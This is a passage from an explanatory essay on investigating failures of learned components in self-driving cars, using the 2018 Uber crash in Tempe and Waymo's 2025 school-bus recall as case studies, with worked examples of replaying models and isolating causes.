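| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
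| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Safety driver takes the wheel |
| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph |

The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

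The labels mattered because the system predicted an object's path from the goal it associated with the label and from the places where it had already detected the object, known as the tracking history. The system normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along it. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system ignored the earlier tracking history.

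Suppose a system detects a woman 6 metres to the left of the car's lane, then detects her at 5.3 metres half a second later. She is approaching at 1.4 m/s and will reach the lane in just under four seconds. If the system changes her label at the second detection, it has only the 5.3-metre position to use. It can't calculate her speed from one position, so it predicts that she will stay where she is.

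Even a steady label might not have prevented the crash if it was wrong. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had kept a label long enough to build a short history, but it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane. A steady "pedestrian" label would have given it a better chance. Uber had not assigned the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but the system could predict a crossing from someone's observed speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

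Uber also limited emergency braking. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the safety driver, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system braked up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision.

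### What the logs explained, and what they didn't

Investigators could read all these rules without looking inside a neural network. They could also see that Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The board calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight part of the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

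Neither the probable cause nor the software rules explain why the system labelled Herzberg a vehicle, then "other", then a bicycle. The NTSB writes that the system failed to classify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, but the crosswalk rule it describes applied to the goal of someone already labelled a pedestrian. The explanation could be right if the classifier also used her location on the map, but the description of the labelling process mentions only the sensors. The only explanation for the wrong label in the final report's analysis of pedestrian detection is that identifying objects is "a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system).

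The board mentions machine learning only in general terms, so the classifier's design is unclear. If it was a trained network, as seems likely, the logs recorded its outputs but not why it produced them. Darkness is not an obvious explanation, since the labels came from lidar, which supplies its own light. The bicycle may have hidden part of Herzberg's outline, or the training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles. The published timeline doesn't show which explanation is correct.

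The National Transportation Safety Board didn't need to establish why the classifier made these errors to recommend better safeguards. It expected an experimental system to make such errors and criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk. But a developer would need that explanation to correct the classifier.

### Investigating a learned component

An investigator should first preserve the sensor data and the exact model. The NTSB recorded the software version, 2018.071.3p1, and the date of the last sensor calibration, five days before the crash. For a neural network, the investigator also needs the weights, the code that prepares the sensor data, and any settings or random numbers that affect the output. Uber supplied the Tempe data, so the board depended on a company it was investigating. The board could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but these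 had no information about the labels.

She can then replay the event by running the preserved model on the preserved data. The model should produce the same labels at the same moments, and if it doesn't, she is missing something that affected them. The playback that Uber gave the board instead displayed what the system had recorded during the crash. If she changes the model and it brakes two seconds earlier, the recorded data no longer match what the car would have detected next, so she has to continue in a simulator.

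An end-to-end model would give the investigator much less to read at this step. She could preserve and replay the model in the same way, but the replay might produce only activations and a planned path. She would see that the path ran into Herzberg, but not whether the model had missed Herzberg, mistaken her for a vehicle or expected her to stop. The model would have no readable rule about crosswalks, though its training data might have included too few mid-road crossings. The investigator could still read the braking delay if it were in separate, hand-written code.

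The next step is to change one thing at a time. She could edit the bicycle out of the sensor data, checking the edit as carefully as she would when removing an object from a picture, and see whether the system then consistently outputs the label "pedestrian". In a modular system, she could also keep the original sensor data, replace the changing labels with a constant "pedestrian", and see whether the planner brakes.

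Some causes become visible only when she combines changes, as Uber's braking rules illustrate. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when it recognised the emergency. Suppose Uber had allowed it to brake at up to 7 m/s² even when it could no longer prevent the collision. A rough calculation gives these impact speeds, assuming that she was still in its path:

| Delay before braking | Fastest allowed increase in braking | Impact speed |
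|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 m/s³ | 39 mph |
| 1 second | 20 m/s³ | 39 mph |
| None | 5 m/s³ | 30 to 35 mph |
| None | 20 m/s³ | about 22 mph |

With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had left before impact. Relaxing this limit would have made almost no difference unless the delay was also removed, in which case it would have made a large one. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed the car to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact.

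Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and braked in time. This version kept the tracking history when a label changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks and no longer suppressed braking. The NTSB notes that it also contained other changes. One of those may have corrected the label, since the three named changes don't obviously explain it. The simulation suggests that the new software would have prevented this crash, but it doesn't isolate the cause because many things changed at once. It was also a weak test of how the software would handle a different crash, because Uber's engineers had had six months to learn from this one.

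To find out why the classifier made the mistake, the investigator would search its training data for images of people pushing bicycles, count them by distance and viewing angle, and check their labels. If there were hardly any, the classifier may never have learned what people pushing bicycles look like. If half were labelled "pedestrian" and half "bicycle", the training data could have made the classifier more likely to switch between labels.

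Recordings from ordinary driving can also help. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between junctions. If the labels in those recordings also kept changing for people without bicycles, the bicycle was probably not the main cause of the changes.

Finally, she has to test the proposed cause on new scenes and write down what she expects before running them. If the bicycle caused the problem by hiding the walker's outline, the labels should be unstable for many people pushing bicycles and steady for the same people walking without one. She should vary their clothing, speed and direction, and include pushchairs to find out whether the problem is limited to bicycles.

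Volvo did something similar for its own emergency braking, though its aim was to see whether the system would have helped. It simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The NTSB reports that the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, is useful additional evidence. Thatcham drove the same model of Volvo towards a moving dummy with a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

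### Waymo's school-bus recall

More recently, Waymo traced a fault to a particular software release, but it is still unclear whether the repair worked. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports of a violation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A driverless Waymo in Atlanta had passed close to where students were getting off a bus, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

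Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an NHTSA form that manufacturers complete. The company had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known problem at stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on after the software determined that they were in the bus's way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

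This explanation is about as detailed as the Tempe timeline. It identifies a change in prediction and a conflict between two driving priorities, but doesn't explain why the new prediction method judged a stationary bus to be obstructed. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. Its account was still more specific than the one in its earlier recall over collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes those collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, which could cover almost any part of the system.

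The repair made staying stopped for the bus a higher priority than getting out of its way. This could work even if the car still misjudged the bus's intentions, much as a rule-based limit can overrule a bad plan. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025, along with other changes to behaviour around school buses. The filing mentions "successful validation" but gives no tests or results. A convincing account would have reported how the old and new software performed on recordings of the violations and on bus encounters that engineers had not used to develop the repair, and whether the cars still moved aside for buses that needed to pass.

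Violations continued after the update. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation there by 1 December. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) describes a new inquiry, which the regulator opened in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026.

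The violation rate may have fallen after the update despite these counts, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, while later incidents could accumulate over a longer period. To calculate the rate, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update. It would also need the number of buses met to interpret Waymo's months without a citation. If the cars had passed no buses illegally in 3,000 independent encounters, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the calculation used for missed cyclists.

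NHTSA also intends to identify what caused the later incidents. If they have the same cause as the earlier ones, the repair was inadequate, but if they have a different cause, the update may have corrected the fault Waymo found and left another in place. Replaying the later incidents with the priority rule switched on and off would help show whether the cause is the same.
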